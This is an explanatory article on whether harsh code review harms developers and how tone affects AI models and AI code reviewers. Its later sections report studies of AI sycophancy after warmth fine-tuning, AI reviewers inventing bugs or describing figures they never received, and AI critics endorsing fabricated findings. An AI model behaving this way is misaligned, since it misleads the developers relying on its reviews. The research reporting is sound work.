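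These checks rule out some explanations, such as that toxic feedback only seems harmful because senior people are both ruder and more demanding. But they don't adjust for how strict or slow a reviewer is, and strictness could affect acceptance directly. A developer's next change has about a 7% chance of going to the same reviewer. If Sam reviews 7% of a developer's later changes and accepts less code than Alex, the developer's score will fall even if their work is as good as before. Using the study's estimates, Sam's acceptance rate would have to be about 9 points lower than Alex's to explain the entire fall in quality, and many reviewers probably differ by that much.

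Reviewers may also not have been assigned entirely at random. One of the configuration files Liu searched for, CODEOWNERS, assigns reviewers according to which files a change touches. In a team that uses only this file, the owner of the payment code reviews every change to it. If that code is unusually difficult and its owner unusually bad-tempered, problems caused by the difficulty will seem to be caused by the owner's temper. The more teams that qualified through this file alone, the less random the assignment was. Liu's comparison of developers and changes is reassuring, but a "bug" label is a poor guide to how hard the bug is to fix.

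GitHub doesn't record feedback given in person, so Liu also compared teams located in one country with teams spread across several. The effect of toxic feedback on the amount of code did not differ significantly between the two groups. But the standard error of that comparison was 1.6 log points, almost three times the main effect, so even a very large difference might not have been significant.

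These doubts don't make it likely that insults help. Insults could be helping only if toxic reviewers' other faults did more harm than the insults did good, and the experiments on rudeness give no reason to expect a benefit in this kind of work. Read cautiously, the evidence suggests that getting a toxic reviewer worsens a developer's code for the next few weeks, and that hostility is probably part of the reason. Nobody yet knows how much harm a single hostile message does.

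### The Linux kernel

Another team of economists, Jahnke, Nyéki and Tsao (2025), studied the same question on the Linux kernel mailing lists, where reviewers have a reputation for harshness. *Manager Feedback Style and Worker Productivity* found that 2% of emails were toxic and 73% entirely neutral. The toxic share is about ten times that on GitHub, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures. People who received a toxic message were 6% more likely to reply with one, and 4% more likely to send one later in a different conversation.

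Jahnke and colleagues used a similar instrument, the maintainer's average toxicity on other patches (the kernel's term for proposed changes). Toxic feedback made a contributor less likely to get the patch accepted. Among the contributor's other patches from the next 30 days, it also lowered the share that eventually entered the kernel by 25 percentage points, from an average of 51%. This second outcome is closer to Liu's, and the effect is in the same direction.

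The instrumental-variable method can go badly wrong, as its result for the current patch shows. Contributors completed 46% of patches on average, and the estimate is that full toxicity lowers this by 144 percentage points, to −98%. Linear models can produce impossible values when they extrapolate from small differences to large ones. But the simple correlation was a fall of only 7 points, and the much larger estimate suggests that harsh maintainers reject more patches for reasons other than their tone. The same person writes the email and decides on the patch, so a strict maintainer who is also rude will make rudeness look very damaging.

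Kernel developers also don't get their maintainers at random. A patch for the memory system goes to the people who maintain it, and they may be harsher because mistakes there are more serious. Jahnke and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using small mailing lists, which often have a single maintainer, and planned to follow people who moved from one list to another, but neither method is as good as random assignment.

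Their newer version adds something that Liu's study lacks. A toxic email might be harmful because it insults the contributor or because it fails to say what is wrong. Jahnke, Tsao and Nyeki (2025), in *Feedback Style and Engineer Productivity*, a talk at a Linux developers' conference in December 2025, tried to separate these by measuring how informative each email was. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to estimate the probability p of each successive word, or piece of a word, and calculated its surprisal:

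surprisal = −log₂ p

A word that has a probability of one-half under the model has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the possible words, weighted by their probabilities. "Looks good to me" is easy to predict and scores low, while a description of an unusual memory fault scores high. With these measures included, Jahnke and colleagues still report a strong negative relationship between toxicity and productivity.

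This control probably removes some of the difference between detailed and empty emails, but doesn't fully separate tone from information, because unpredictable words aren't always useful. An inventive insult would have high surprisal and no technical content, while "add a null check" is a common phrase that gives the author a specific fix.

An experiment that changed reviewers' tone directly would avoid many of these problems. *Timely Feedback and Toxic Communication* (Au-Yeung and Liu, 2025), registered in October 2025, describes one set on an online collaboration platform. Each user who sends a toxic message is randomly assigned to get a private reminder that it may seem rude, a public reminder or no reminder. For up to six weeks, the researchers track toxicity, code submitted and the share accepted, both for the sender and for others in the same conversation or project. If reminded senders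 become more polite and the people around them then write more or better code, the senders' skill and seniority can't explain it, because chance decided who got a reminder. But the researchers planned to stop at 500 users per group or after eight weeks, which may leave too few users to detect an effect on other people's code.

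## Does harsh review drive developers away?

Many developers say that harsh review makes them want to leave, but it is harder to show that they actually do. Liu's estimate that toxic feedback makes people quit their firms is preliminary and implausibly large, so most of the evidence comes from surveys, studies of whole projects and a few well-known cases.

### What developers say they would do

Gunawardena and colleagues asked 93 software practitioners to imagine submitting two pieces of code for review. The participants read a constructive comment on one piece, such as "You don't need to protect instanceOf against null pointers", and a destructive comment on the other, such as "This is seriously obtuse". The researchers took the code and comments from real open-source projects and randomly assigned which code got which kind of comment. The table shows the average answers on a scale from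 −2 (very unmotivated, or strongly disagree) to +2 (very motivated, or strongly agree).

| Answer after reading the comment | Constructive | Destructive | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated to continue the task | 1.11 | −0.13 | −1.25 |
| Motivated to continue on the project | 1.16 | −0.30 | −1.58 |
| Motivated to keep working with the reviewer | 1.14 | −1.16 | −2.39 |
| The feedback is valid | 1.41 | 0.43 | −0.89 |
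| The feedback would help me improve the code | 1.34 | −0.47 | −1.48 |

These effects are very large, but people who received destructive comments felt roughly neutral about the task and the project. They clearly didn't want to keep working with the reviewer, though. A company can assign a different reviewer, but in an open-source project with only one maintainer, a developer can avoid the reviewer only by leaving.

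The destructive comments were both vague and rude, so the survey can't show which did the harm. For example, "This is seriously obtuse" doesn't say what is wrong. It also criticizes the code rather than its author, so it is closer to a blunt, vague comment than to an insult. Fifty of the participants' replies to reviewers asked for more information, and 41 of those were responses to destructive comments. Vagueness probably explains most of these requests, since even a polite "this could be clearer" would have needed explaining. Rudeness may explain more of the reluctance to work with the reviewer.

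The participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and people tend to overestimate how strongly they will react to an event. Leaving a job can be much harder than saying you would avoid a reviewer.

Asked what matters more when writing a comment, 20 of 88 participants chose improving the code over avoiding a negative reaction, 67 said both matter equally, and one chose avoiding the reaction. Some of the 20 may think polite comments improve the code more, so their answer isn't necessarily a defense of rudeness. A more direct question asked whether participants minded inconsiderate feedback if it improved the code. Men were neutral on average (−0.05), while women mostly minded (−0.98). One participant defended harshness, writing that when a developer keeps repeating a mistake, negative feedback is sometimes "the only way to get through".

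### Pushback at Google

*Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2020) studied "pushback", defined as perceived unnecessary interpersonal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. Among 1,317 developers surveyed at Google, 87% were at least moderately satisfied with code review and 96% said it improved their code at least a moderate amount, but 57% had a bad experience with it at least once a quarter.

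Few of those experiences involved hostility. The researchers also asked 606 authors about one review each, and weighted the answers to represent reviews at Google generally. About 2% of authors reported interpersonal conflict, 3% reported frustration and 5% thought the reviewer had withheld approval for too long. At a 2% rate, a developer who submits five changes a week would run into conflict about five times a year.

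In earlier interviews with 14 developers, some described feeling shock, guilt or shame after aggressive comments. Some later stopped sending changes to the same reviewer, or avoided projects where they would have to work together again. A company wouldn't record this as a departure, but the code's owners would still lose a contributor. The survey covered only people who still worked at Google, so it missed anyone who had already left because of a reviewer.

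Tone was only one cause of bad reviews. Of the 210 examples that developers volunteered, 68 involved excessive delays, 57 excessive nitpicking and 45 confrontational comments. Reviews that took a lot of the reviewer's and the author's time were no more likely than ordinary ones to involve pushback if they finished in a few rounds of comments. When they also ran to nine or more rounds, 49% of authors reported some form of pushback. Developers seem to accept long and detailed criticism if it comes in a few rounds.

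Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, found that White, male and younger engineers at Google received less pushback. According to a news report, *Google looks to reduce pushback bias in developers software code review*, the odds of pushback were 21% higher for women than for men, and 54% higher for Black engineers, 42% higher for Asian engineers and 15% higher for Latinx engineers than for White engineers. If White engineers met pushback in 2% of their reviews, Black engineers would meet it in about 3%.

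Murphy-Hill and Cheng estimate that Google loses more than 1,000 engineer hours a day to the extra pushback that non-White and non-male engineers receive, or about 4% of the time engineers spend responding to reviewers' comments. The estimate leaves out the pushback that everyone gets and the cost of replacing people who quit.

If reviewers are reacting to who wrote the code, hiding the author's name should help. *Using research to make code review more equitable* (Murphy-Hill, 2022) describes a trial in which 300 Google developers reviewed code without the author's name at the top. Reviews took about as long as before and seemed similar in quality. Murphy-Hill hoped anonymous review would narrow the gaps in pushback, but gave no figures on whether it did.

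### From stated intentions to departures

Egelman and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a survey of 13 developers who had dropped out of open-source projects. Six of them blamed a poor reception. The sample is tiny, and a poor reception can also mean getting no reply.

Bharadwaj, Santos and Trinkenreich (2025), in *The Shifting Sands of Toxicity*, analysed two much larger surveys by GitHub, with 5,495 complete responses in 2017 and 8,452 in 2024. The share of respondents who had personally experienced hostile behaviour, from rudeness to stalking, rose from 12.3% to 15.1%, but rudeness itself did not increase significantly. Respondents who had experienced rudeness were more likely to say they had stopped contributing to a project. Their odds of saying so were about ten times those of other respondents in 2017, and more than 45 times in 2024.

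The second ratio is much less impressive than it looks, because GitHub asked people what they had done *as a result of* experiencing or witnessing such behaviour. People who had never encountered any couldn't have left a project because of it, so the comparison group had little to report. If 20% of people who experienced rudeness had left a project over it, and 0.5% of the others had left over something they witnessed, the odds ratio would be about 50, even if both groups left projects equally often for other reasons, such as a new job.

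The survey also can't support Bharadwaj and colleagues' statement that hostile experiences account for 41% of the variance in decisions to leave, because it didn't record decisions to leave for other reasons. GitHub invited only people active on the site, so the survey missed anyone who had left it altogether because of rudeness.

Records of what people wrote avoid some of these problems, but they make it hard to separate the effect of an insult from the effect of its circumstances. In *The Landscape of Toxicity*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025) ran an automatic detector on 101.5 million comments from 2,828 GitHub projects, and it classed 0.74% of them as toxic. Toxic comments were more common on changes that took longer to review, drew more comments or ended in rejection. Each of these could make a contributor leave even without an insult, so when someone leaves after a toxic comment, the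 comment may not be the main reason.

Sarker and colleagues didn't measure whether people left, and *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* leaves that question to future work. The second project classed 0.76% of more than 124,000 conversations as toxic. Sarker and colleagues' similar percentage is a share of comments, and their pull requests average about six comments each. If the toxic comments were spread evenly, nearly 5% of pull requests would contain one. Toxic comments probably cluster in the same arguments, which would lower that figure. The two projects also sampled different discussions, and Sarker and colleagues deliberately added video game projects, where swearing is common. Researchers therefore don't even agree on how many contributors encounter toxicity.

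Sarker and colleagues also found that women and newcomers were no more likely than others to be targets of toxic comments, and were less likely in some kinds of project. Google's results concern pushback, which is different from toxicity, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A woman could receive fewer swear words than her male colleagues but more demands for needless changes. People who expect hostility may also avoid it in ways that distort the data. One participant in Gunawardena and colleagues' study contributes from an account that doesn't reveal her gender, because her main account "gets more snark".

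Sokiyna and Sharma come closest to measuring departures on a large scale. They compared each project with itself in different quarters from 2015 to 2024, so permanent differences between projects can't explain their finding. Toxicity predicted a loss of contributors only in projects that were already shrinking, where a rise in toxicity predicted about 11 fewer active contributors in the following quarter.

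People may have left even though there was no effect on average. If five people quit over insults and five others join, the number of developers stays the same, but the project has lost five people who knew its code. The sample could also leave out the worst cases. Every project has an entry for all 40 quarters, and if Sokiyna and Sharma got this by including only projects that lasted the whole decade, they excluded any that toxicity destroyed.

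Lost funding could explain the result for shrinking projects. When a project loses its funding, the people who remain have more work, lose their tempers more often and start looking for other jobs, so toxicity would predict departures without causing them. It is also plausible that insults do more damage when people are already thinking of leaving. These data fit both explanations.

### The Linux kernel

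The best-known dispute over harsh review concerns Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what enters the kernel. In July 2013 he encouraged another senior maintainer to shout at people more. Sage Sharp, who maintained the kernel's USB 3.0 driver, objected on the mailing list that Torvalds was "advocating for physical intimidation and violence".

Torvalds defended his style that summer by arguing that readers of an email miss subtle objections, so he had to make his position unmistakable. He also thought that demands for professional behaviour lead to fake politeness, in which people hide their anger and attack each other indirectly. The first argument has some merit, since people do overlook hints, but a reviewer can be unmistakable without insulting anyone, for example by writing "I will not merge this".

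Egelman and colleagues quote a harsh kernel review from 2015. The reviewer objects that a piece of code is hard to read, inefficient and not particularly safe, and calls anyone who disagrees "just incompetent and out to lunch". The insult adds little, since all three objections would stand without it.

A stronger defence of harsh review is that a project like Linux has to put some people off. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) compares bad code to pollution. Each contributor benefits from getting a change accepted, but everyone has to deal with the faults it introduces, and maintainers have little time to check for them. Egelman and colleagues cite research that found some open-source communities deliberately use frequent rejection and harsh language as "congestion control". On this view, harsh review is good for a project if it drives the right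 people away.

Insults are a poor way to select developers, however. A rejection with a reason deters people whose code is bad, but an insult deters people who dislike insults, even if they are excellent programmers.

Sharp was evidently a capable developer. In October 2015 they wrote in a blog post that they had stopped working on the kernel and would never send it another patch if given the choice. They asked for more respectful communication, and for more maintainers to share the work so that the existing ones "wouldn't have to be terse or blunt". Sharp's complaint therefore covered terseness and bluntness as well as personal attacks. A single departure can't show how many others left for similar reasons, or how many stayed because they liked the maintainers' frankness.

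In September 2018 Torvalds apologised for years of personal attacks in his emails and took about a month off to get help with understanding other people's emotions. The kernel developers adopted a widely used code of conduct, the Contributor Covenant, and a committee now handles complaints under it. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* traces the code of conduct partly to the 2013 exchange with Sharp. Elsewhere in open source, some developers opposed codes of conduct because they believed software would get worse without "brutal honesty", and a few boycotted projects that had one.

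Conflicts on the kernel lists have continued. In September 2024 Kent Overstreet, who maintained the bcachefs file system, told another developer to get his head examined. The committee, with the project advisory board's approval, barred him from submitting changes for one release. After further disputes, largely about following the release rules, Torvalds dropped bcachefs from the kernel in 2025.

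Enforcing a code of conduct can also harm a project. Liao (2025), in *Organizational Resilience*, found that when a key member leaves an open-source organisation, its development and releases fall permanently, by up to 0.8 standard deviations on average. The study isn't about tone, but a project could suffer this loss if a harsh maintainer drives out a key colleague, or if it removes a harsh maintainer who is a key member.

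Torvalds is still blunt. In August 2025 he rejected a set of changes for RISC-V processors as "garbage", explaining that they had arrived too late and that one of the new functions made the code harder to understand. He was harsh, but mostly about the work rather than the person who sent it. The code of conduct has evidently not stopped maintainers from rejecting bad code in strong terms.

### Rules and reminders

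Written rules seem to do little by themselves. Sokiyna and Sharma found that governance documents didn't weaken the link between toxicity and the loss of contributors in shrinking projects, though projects tended to adopt them in response to trouble, which makes the documents' effect hard to judge. They also found some evidence that foundation sponsorship protected projects, perhaps because foundations have staff who can enforce the rules.

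Google tried reminding reviewers to be respectful in Gerrit, a code review tool that it and many open-source projects use. *Did Gerrit's Respectful Code Review Reminders Reduce Comment Toxicity?* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) found that the reminders had little effect and that toxicity sometimes increased.

One possible reason is that rude reviewers don't think the reminder applies to them. In Gunawardena and colleagues' survey, 19 of the 87 people who received code reviews had received inconsiderate feedback in the past year, but only one person admitted to giving any. Some may have been embarrassed to admit it, and others may not have noticed how they sounded. Or a few reviewers may write most of the rude comments, as Liu found on GitHub. A reminder to everyone would then mostly reach people who were already polite. Reminding only those who have just sent a toxic message, as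 Au-Yeung and Liu planned to do, might work better, as might tools that offer to rewrite the comment.

### Did the code get better or worse?

The kernel's code should have got worse after the 2018 apology if harshness had been protecting it, and better if harshness had been driving out good programmers. No study appears to have tested either prediction. Comparing bug counts before and after the apology wouldn't settle the question, because automated testing of the kernel expanded greatly in the same years and exposed many faults that people would previously have missed. Counts of security flaws wouldn't settle it either, because the kernel developers began assigning official identifiers to flaws themselves in February 2024 and recorded far more of them than before.

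The evidence is indirect. In their kernel study, Jahnke and colleagues counted accepted patches, not bugs. Google's survey shows that developers can value code review highly where conflict is rare, so hostility doesn't seem necessary for useful review. But the survey measures developers' opinions, and Google, unlike a volunteer project, can pay people to stay and finish their revisions.

Kernel developers already record much of the data a better study would need. When they fix a bug, they often name the change that introduced it, so a researcher could count how many of the patches each maintainer accepted later needed fixing. The researcher could then compare maintainers who became more polite after 2018 with those who had always been polite. This would remove the effect of improvements in software testing, as long as they affected both groups equally. If the first group began to let through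 more bugs relative to the second, that would be evidence that harshness improves correctness.

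## Does tone change what an AI model gets right?

Companies can change how an AI model sounds by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of the style they want) or by describing the style in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Either method might also change what the model gets right, because models learn from human writing, and people who want to seem kind often soften the truth.

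### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested this on five models: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies as if the user's closest friend had written it. They told GPT-4o to be empathetic, reassuring and informal, and to keep every fact. They then fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten replies. If warmth affected only style, the models should have remained as accurate as before.

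Ibrahim and colleagues tested the original models and the versions trained to be warm on trivia, medical questions, questions that invite common misconceptions and questions about conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase on medical questions (8.6 points) and the smallest on trivia (4.9).

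The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy, and AI code reviewers have many chances to do it. If the developer of the payment page writes in the description that every customer has a saved card, a sycophantic reviewer might accept this and miss the crash.

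On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except Llama-8B, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. A company that ran only those tests could release a warm model without noticing the problem.

### Seven points or thirty?

The paper's abstract gives a much larger effect, an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), still has both figures, and neither version's main text reconciles them. Even when users expressed an emotion and a false belief together, the average gap was only 12.1 points.

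The range probably describes particular models in particular conditions. The scales of the published charts suggest that losses varied a lot, running to about 6 points for GPT-4o and about 25 for Qwen-32B. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote in their university's announcement that warm chatbots were up to 30% less accurate, which differs from a loss of 30 percentage points. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, losing 30 percentage points leaves 50%, but losing 30% of its accuracy leaves 56%. The averages of 7 and 11 points are better guides to the typical effect.

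### "Cold" doesn't mean hostile

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained some models on "cold" versions of the same replies. They used Qwen-32B and Llama-70B in the 2025 paper and added GPT-4o in the published version. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.

This supports direct wording but is not evidence for or against hostility. The instructions for the cold replies specified concise, direct and informative messages without reassurance, exclamation marks or the word "we", but not insults. A cold reply is at most blunt, like "On line 42 the card is null if the customer has none saved."

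The warm replies were also much warmer than ordinary courtesy. A reviewer who writes "Could you add a null check?" is being polite, but isn't validating the author's feelings or posing as a close friend. So we can't conclude from this experiment that saying "thanks" lowers accuracy by 7 points.

The GPT-4o comparison is weaker because Ibrahim and colleagues used a lower learning rate for the cold version than for the warm one. They chose it because cold training was less stable, but a lower rate also changes the model less, so it might reduce accuracy less. They used identical settings for the other models. When they asked for warmth in a system prompt instead of fine-tuning, the losses in accuracy were smaller and less consistent.

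### Is warmth really to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused the loss of accuracy, not the warmth. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, training one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites. The version trained on the original replies often lost at least as much accuracy as the warm one. For example, a small DeepSeek model's score on mathematics problems fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones.

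This is a good control, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't run it. Their cold replies were rewrites too, so they never tested the effect of training on the original replies. But the missing control doesn't show that the data caused the losses in their experiment. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations and badly damaged some models' mathematical ability, while Ibrahim and colleagues' models kept theirs. Fine-tuning on the original replies to the same 1,617 conversations would be a fairer test.

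Shi and colleagues also tried to keep the benefits of warmth without the errors. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests and matched the tone to the task, using a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one for resisting false beliefs, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. They trained other models to answer the same questions warmly throughout. Most of the earlier losses disappeared with both versions, which supports their argument about data.

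One of their tests measures honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says it believes. The test has only 125 questions, but models trained to be warm everywhere scored lower than models with matched tones in all six comparisons, across three models and two training sets. With the smaller training set, warmth everywhere reduced Llama's score from 50% to 27%, while matched tones reduced it to 42%.

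However, matching tone to task lowered Llama's score for writing code from 43% to 32%, while training it to be warm on every task raised the score to 50%. Llama also remained very sycophantic after tone matching, resisting the user's opinion on only 9.6% of questions, up from 3.7%. All three models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so these results are weak evidence of how those would respond.

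### What a strict prompt does

If a warm model is too agreeable, telling it to be strict might seem to be the remedy. But a reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, and strictness affects both. Precision and recall measure them:

precision = real faults reported / all faults reported

recall = real faults reported / all real faults

Reviewers can face a trade-off between recall (missing fewer faults) and precision (raising fewer false alarms). OpenAI encountered it in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise AI-written code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that CriticGPT caught more bugs than people working alone, and that evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. But it also invented bugs, though people working with the model invented fewer than it did alone.

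In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how stricter instructions affect AI models' judgements of research proposals. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, leaving out the results. Going by the original reviewers' scores, 458 were weak and 641 were sound. Twelve AI models judged the proposals under a standard prompt and a strict one. The strict prompt included instructions to rate a proposal "low" unless the evidence for its rigour was clear, and to prefer "low" when information was missing.

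The table converts the average rates into numbers of proposals and treats each rejection as a reported fault.

| Prompt | Weak proposals rejected (of 458) | Sound proposals rejected (of 641) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 119 | 53 | 69% | 26% |
| Strict | 367 | 409 | 47% | 80% |

The strict prompt rejected three times as many weak proposals, but also nearly eight times as many sound ones. Its precision was only slightly better than the 42% that a program would get by rejecting everything.

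The strict prompt added 604 rejections, about 41% of which were of weak proposals. If the same number had been picked at random from the proposals that passed under the standard prompt, about 37% would have been weak. On average, then, the strict prompt made the models reject many more proposals but hardly improved their choice of which to reject.

False alarms matter even more when faults are rare. Suppose the same rates applied to 100 code changes, 10 of them faulty. The standard prompt would flag about 3 faulty changes and 7 sound ones, and the strict prompt about 8 faulty changes and 57 sound ones. Someone who counted only the faults found would prefer the strict prompt and overlook its roughly 50 extra false alarms.

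The averages hide large differences between models. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected nearly every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 became more balanced. It caught 72% of the weak proposals, up from 28%, and still approved 66% of the sound ones. A strict prompt can therefore help a model that is too lenient, but teams would have to test the prompt on work they already know to be sound or weak.

The ICLR reviewers had seen each paper's results and the models hadn't, so the reviewers' scores are an imperfect standard. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. By their judgements, the strict prompt again caught more of the weak proposals (85% instead of 35%) but also rejected more of the sound ones (about 68% instead of 9%).

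The strict prompt changed the threshold for reporting a fault by changing what the model should do when in doubt. None of its wording was rude.

### Playing the harsh reviewer

Some developers give an AI reviewer a persona, such as a demanding critic. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) had a model review 1,963 ICLR papers and recommend whether to accept them. A neutral version's recommendations matched the conference's decisions 70.6% of the time, compared with 53.6% for a critical persona and 46.8% for a permissive one.

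The critical persona seems better than the permissive one only because the conference had rejected slightly more than half of these papers. Rejecting every paper would have scored about 54.5%, and accepting every paper about 45.5%. When Sahu and colleagues gave accepted and rejected papers equal weight, both personas scored about 50%, the same as guessing, because they had largely made the model give a fixed answer instead of judging each paper.

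The critical persona's reviews weren't more useful either. Another AI model compared reviews for depth, clarity, helpfulness and practical suggestions, and ranked the critical persona's below the neutral and permissive versions'. AI judges have their own biases, but this ranking is plausible because a reviewer that rejects nearly everything doesn't need to engage much with any particular paper.

The best result, 81.8%, came from a system that combined all the personas' reviews with a rebuttal and checked the reviewers' claims against the paper. That is close to the average human reviewer's 83.9%. The personas were useful here for raising different objections, which a separate step then filtered.

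Giving an AI reviewer a more specific task may work better than giving it a harsher character. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers of papers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they hadn't received. *FLAWS* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Liu and Shah in which models found flaws better when asked specifically to look for errors than when asked to review the whole paper. An instruction such as "Check whether each conclusion follows from the reported results" calls for closer scrutiny without encouraging a lower opinion of the work.

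### Code reviewers have the opposite problem

AI models tend to approve weak research too easily, but they often reject correct programs when they review code. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on code that describes computer hardware, concludes that they rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs. A strict prompt would be a poor remedy for these mistaken rejections.

Even asking for more detail can make an AI code reviewer stricter. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked models whether short programs met written requirements. The models rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation, or for an explanation and a fix, than when it asked only for a verdict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

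Asking the models for an explanation and a fix made them reject more correct programs (16.0%, up from 10.6%). The share of buggy programs they accepted hardly changed (1.0% and 0.8%). As Farrag notes, OpenAI's 2024 work also found that longer critiques can contain more invented faults.

However, Farrag checked the rejected programs and found bugs in dozens that the benchmark listed as correct. In 29 of 39 newly confirmed cases, a model that rejected the program had named the bug. With corrected labels, the rejection rates for correct programs fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. The same problem could affect any precision figure in this area, because a real bug counts as a false alarm if the benchmark's labels missed it.

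The remaining increase is small, but if 10 in every 100 programs were buggy, it would lower the reviewer's precision from about 75% to about 65%. Most teams would probably accept that loss because the developer would also get an explanation and a proposed fix, and 93% of the fixes for buggy programs passed the tests.

The order in which a prompt asks for the verdict and the reasoning may also matter. The models in Farrag's experiment gave a verdict and then explained it, so their explanations may have just justified a decision already made. *RTLReviewBench* found that asking for the reasoning first improved reviews more than any other change it tested. Unlike a strict persona, this order doesn't steer the model toward a particular verdict.

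Precision can be far lower when a reviewer has to find faults in real code changes instead of judging a short program. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared its own tool with versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Two versions of Claude Code found 23–29% of the known faults, but only 7–8% of their comments matched a known fault. OpenCodeReview found fewer faults (12–20%) with much higher precision (25–38%), partly by deleting comments that the code contradicted. Its developers ran the comparison, and some unmatched comments may describe real faults that nobody had recorded.

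### Sounding serious and looking twice

An AI reviewer's severity labels may do little to help developers pick out its true findings. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one AI model reviewed another's work and labelled 70.0% of its true findings "Major" or "Critical", but also 54.7% of its false ones. If 30% of all findings were true, a finding with one of those labels would have about a 35% chance of being true. Some of the "false" findings may have been real, because the study counted correct reports of older faults as errors.

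The labels were more informative when a model reviewed its own work. In that case, 54.5% of real findings had a serious label, but so did 28.2% of false ones. A reviewer can honestly label a nonexistent fault "Critical" because it would be critical if it existed.

Asking for a second look doesn't reliably help either. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a second pass had lower precision than a single pass (21.0% vs. 26.2%) and lower recall (22.7% vs. 28.3%). A model that has just searched for faults may have few real ones left to find, and asking it to search again may prompt it to report something anyway.

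### AI critics of AI reviewers

Another way to catch bad findings is to have one AI agent challenge another. *Adversarial Review* (2026) paired a reviewer with a critic and scored the results by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The first version scored 0.457, while the other three methods scored about 0.50.

The critic sometimes failed by agreeing too much. In one case, the reviewer reported one real bug and a few tentative concerns. The critic endorsed all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. A judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In another case, the critic raised a real problem, but the final review left it out. After the researchers revised the instructions to address both failures, the score rose to 0.533, the highest of the four.

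Hostile instructions don't guarantee independent judgement. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some told to attack the finding, all agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular security flaw. The flaw didn't exist, and running the single test that showed this was more useful than adding another critic.

False alarms on this scale can end a review program. According to the same paper, the software project curl closed its reward program for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

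These critics were adversarial because they had instructions to look for reasons to reject a claim. Neither experiment compared rude critics with polite ones, so the experiments can't show whether insults between agents make a difference.

### Does it help to insult the model?

Increasingly, AI also writes the code under review. Some people think AI models work better after an insult, even though a human developer might work worse. The best-known evidence is from Dobariya and Kumar (2025). *Mind Your Tone* tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, from "Would you be so kind" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered 80.8% correctly when the wording was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude.

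A 4-point gap on 50 questions is a difference of only two questions. Dobariya and Kumar found it statistically significant because it recurred when they repeated the same questions ten times. GPT-4o would therefore probably do slightly better on those 50 questions again, but the result is little evidence of how it would do on others.

Dobariya and Kumar's follow-up, *Mind Your Tone* (2026), didn't reproduce the advantage of rude prompts. On the same 50 questions, GPT-4o scored 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones. The follow-up also tested four models on 570 questions from a standard test, and added flattering and threatening prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven tones.

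| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Threats lowered accuracy in three of the four models, by as much as 11 points in GPT-5-nano, and raised it by about 1 point in the fourth. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy by about 10 points, more than threats did. This fits the idea that long, irrelevant openings, pleasant or not, distract some smaller models, although the experiment didn't test that explanation.

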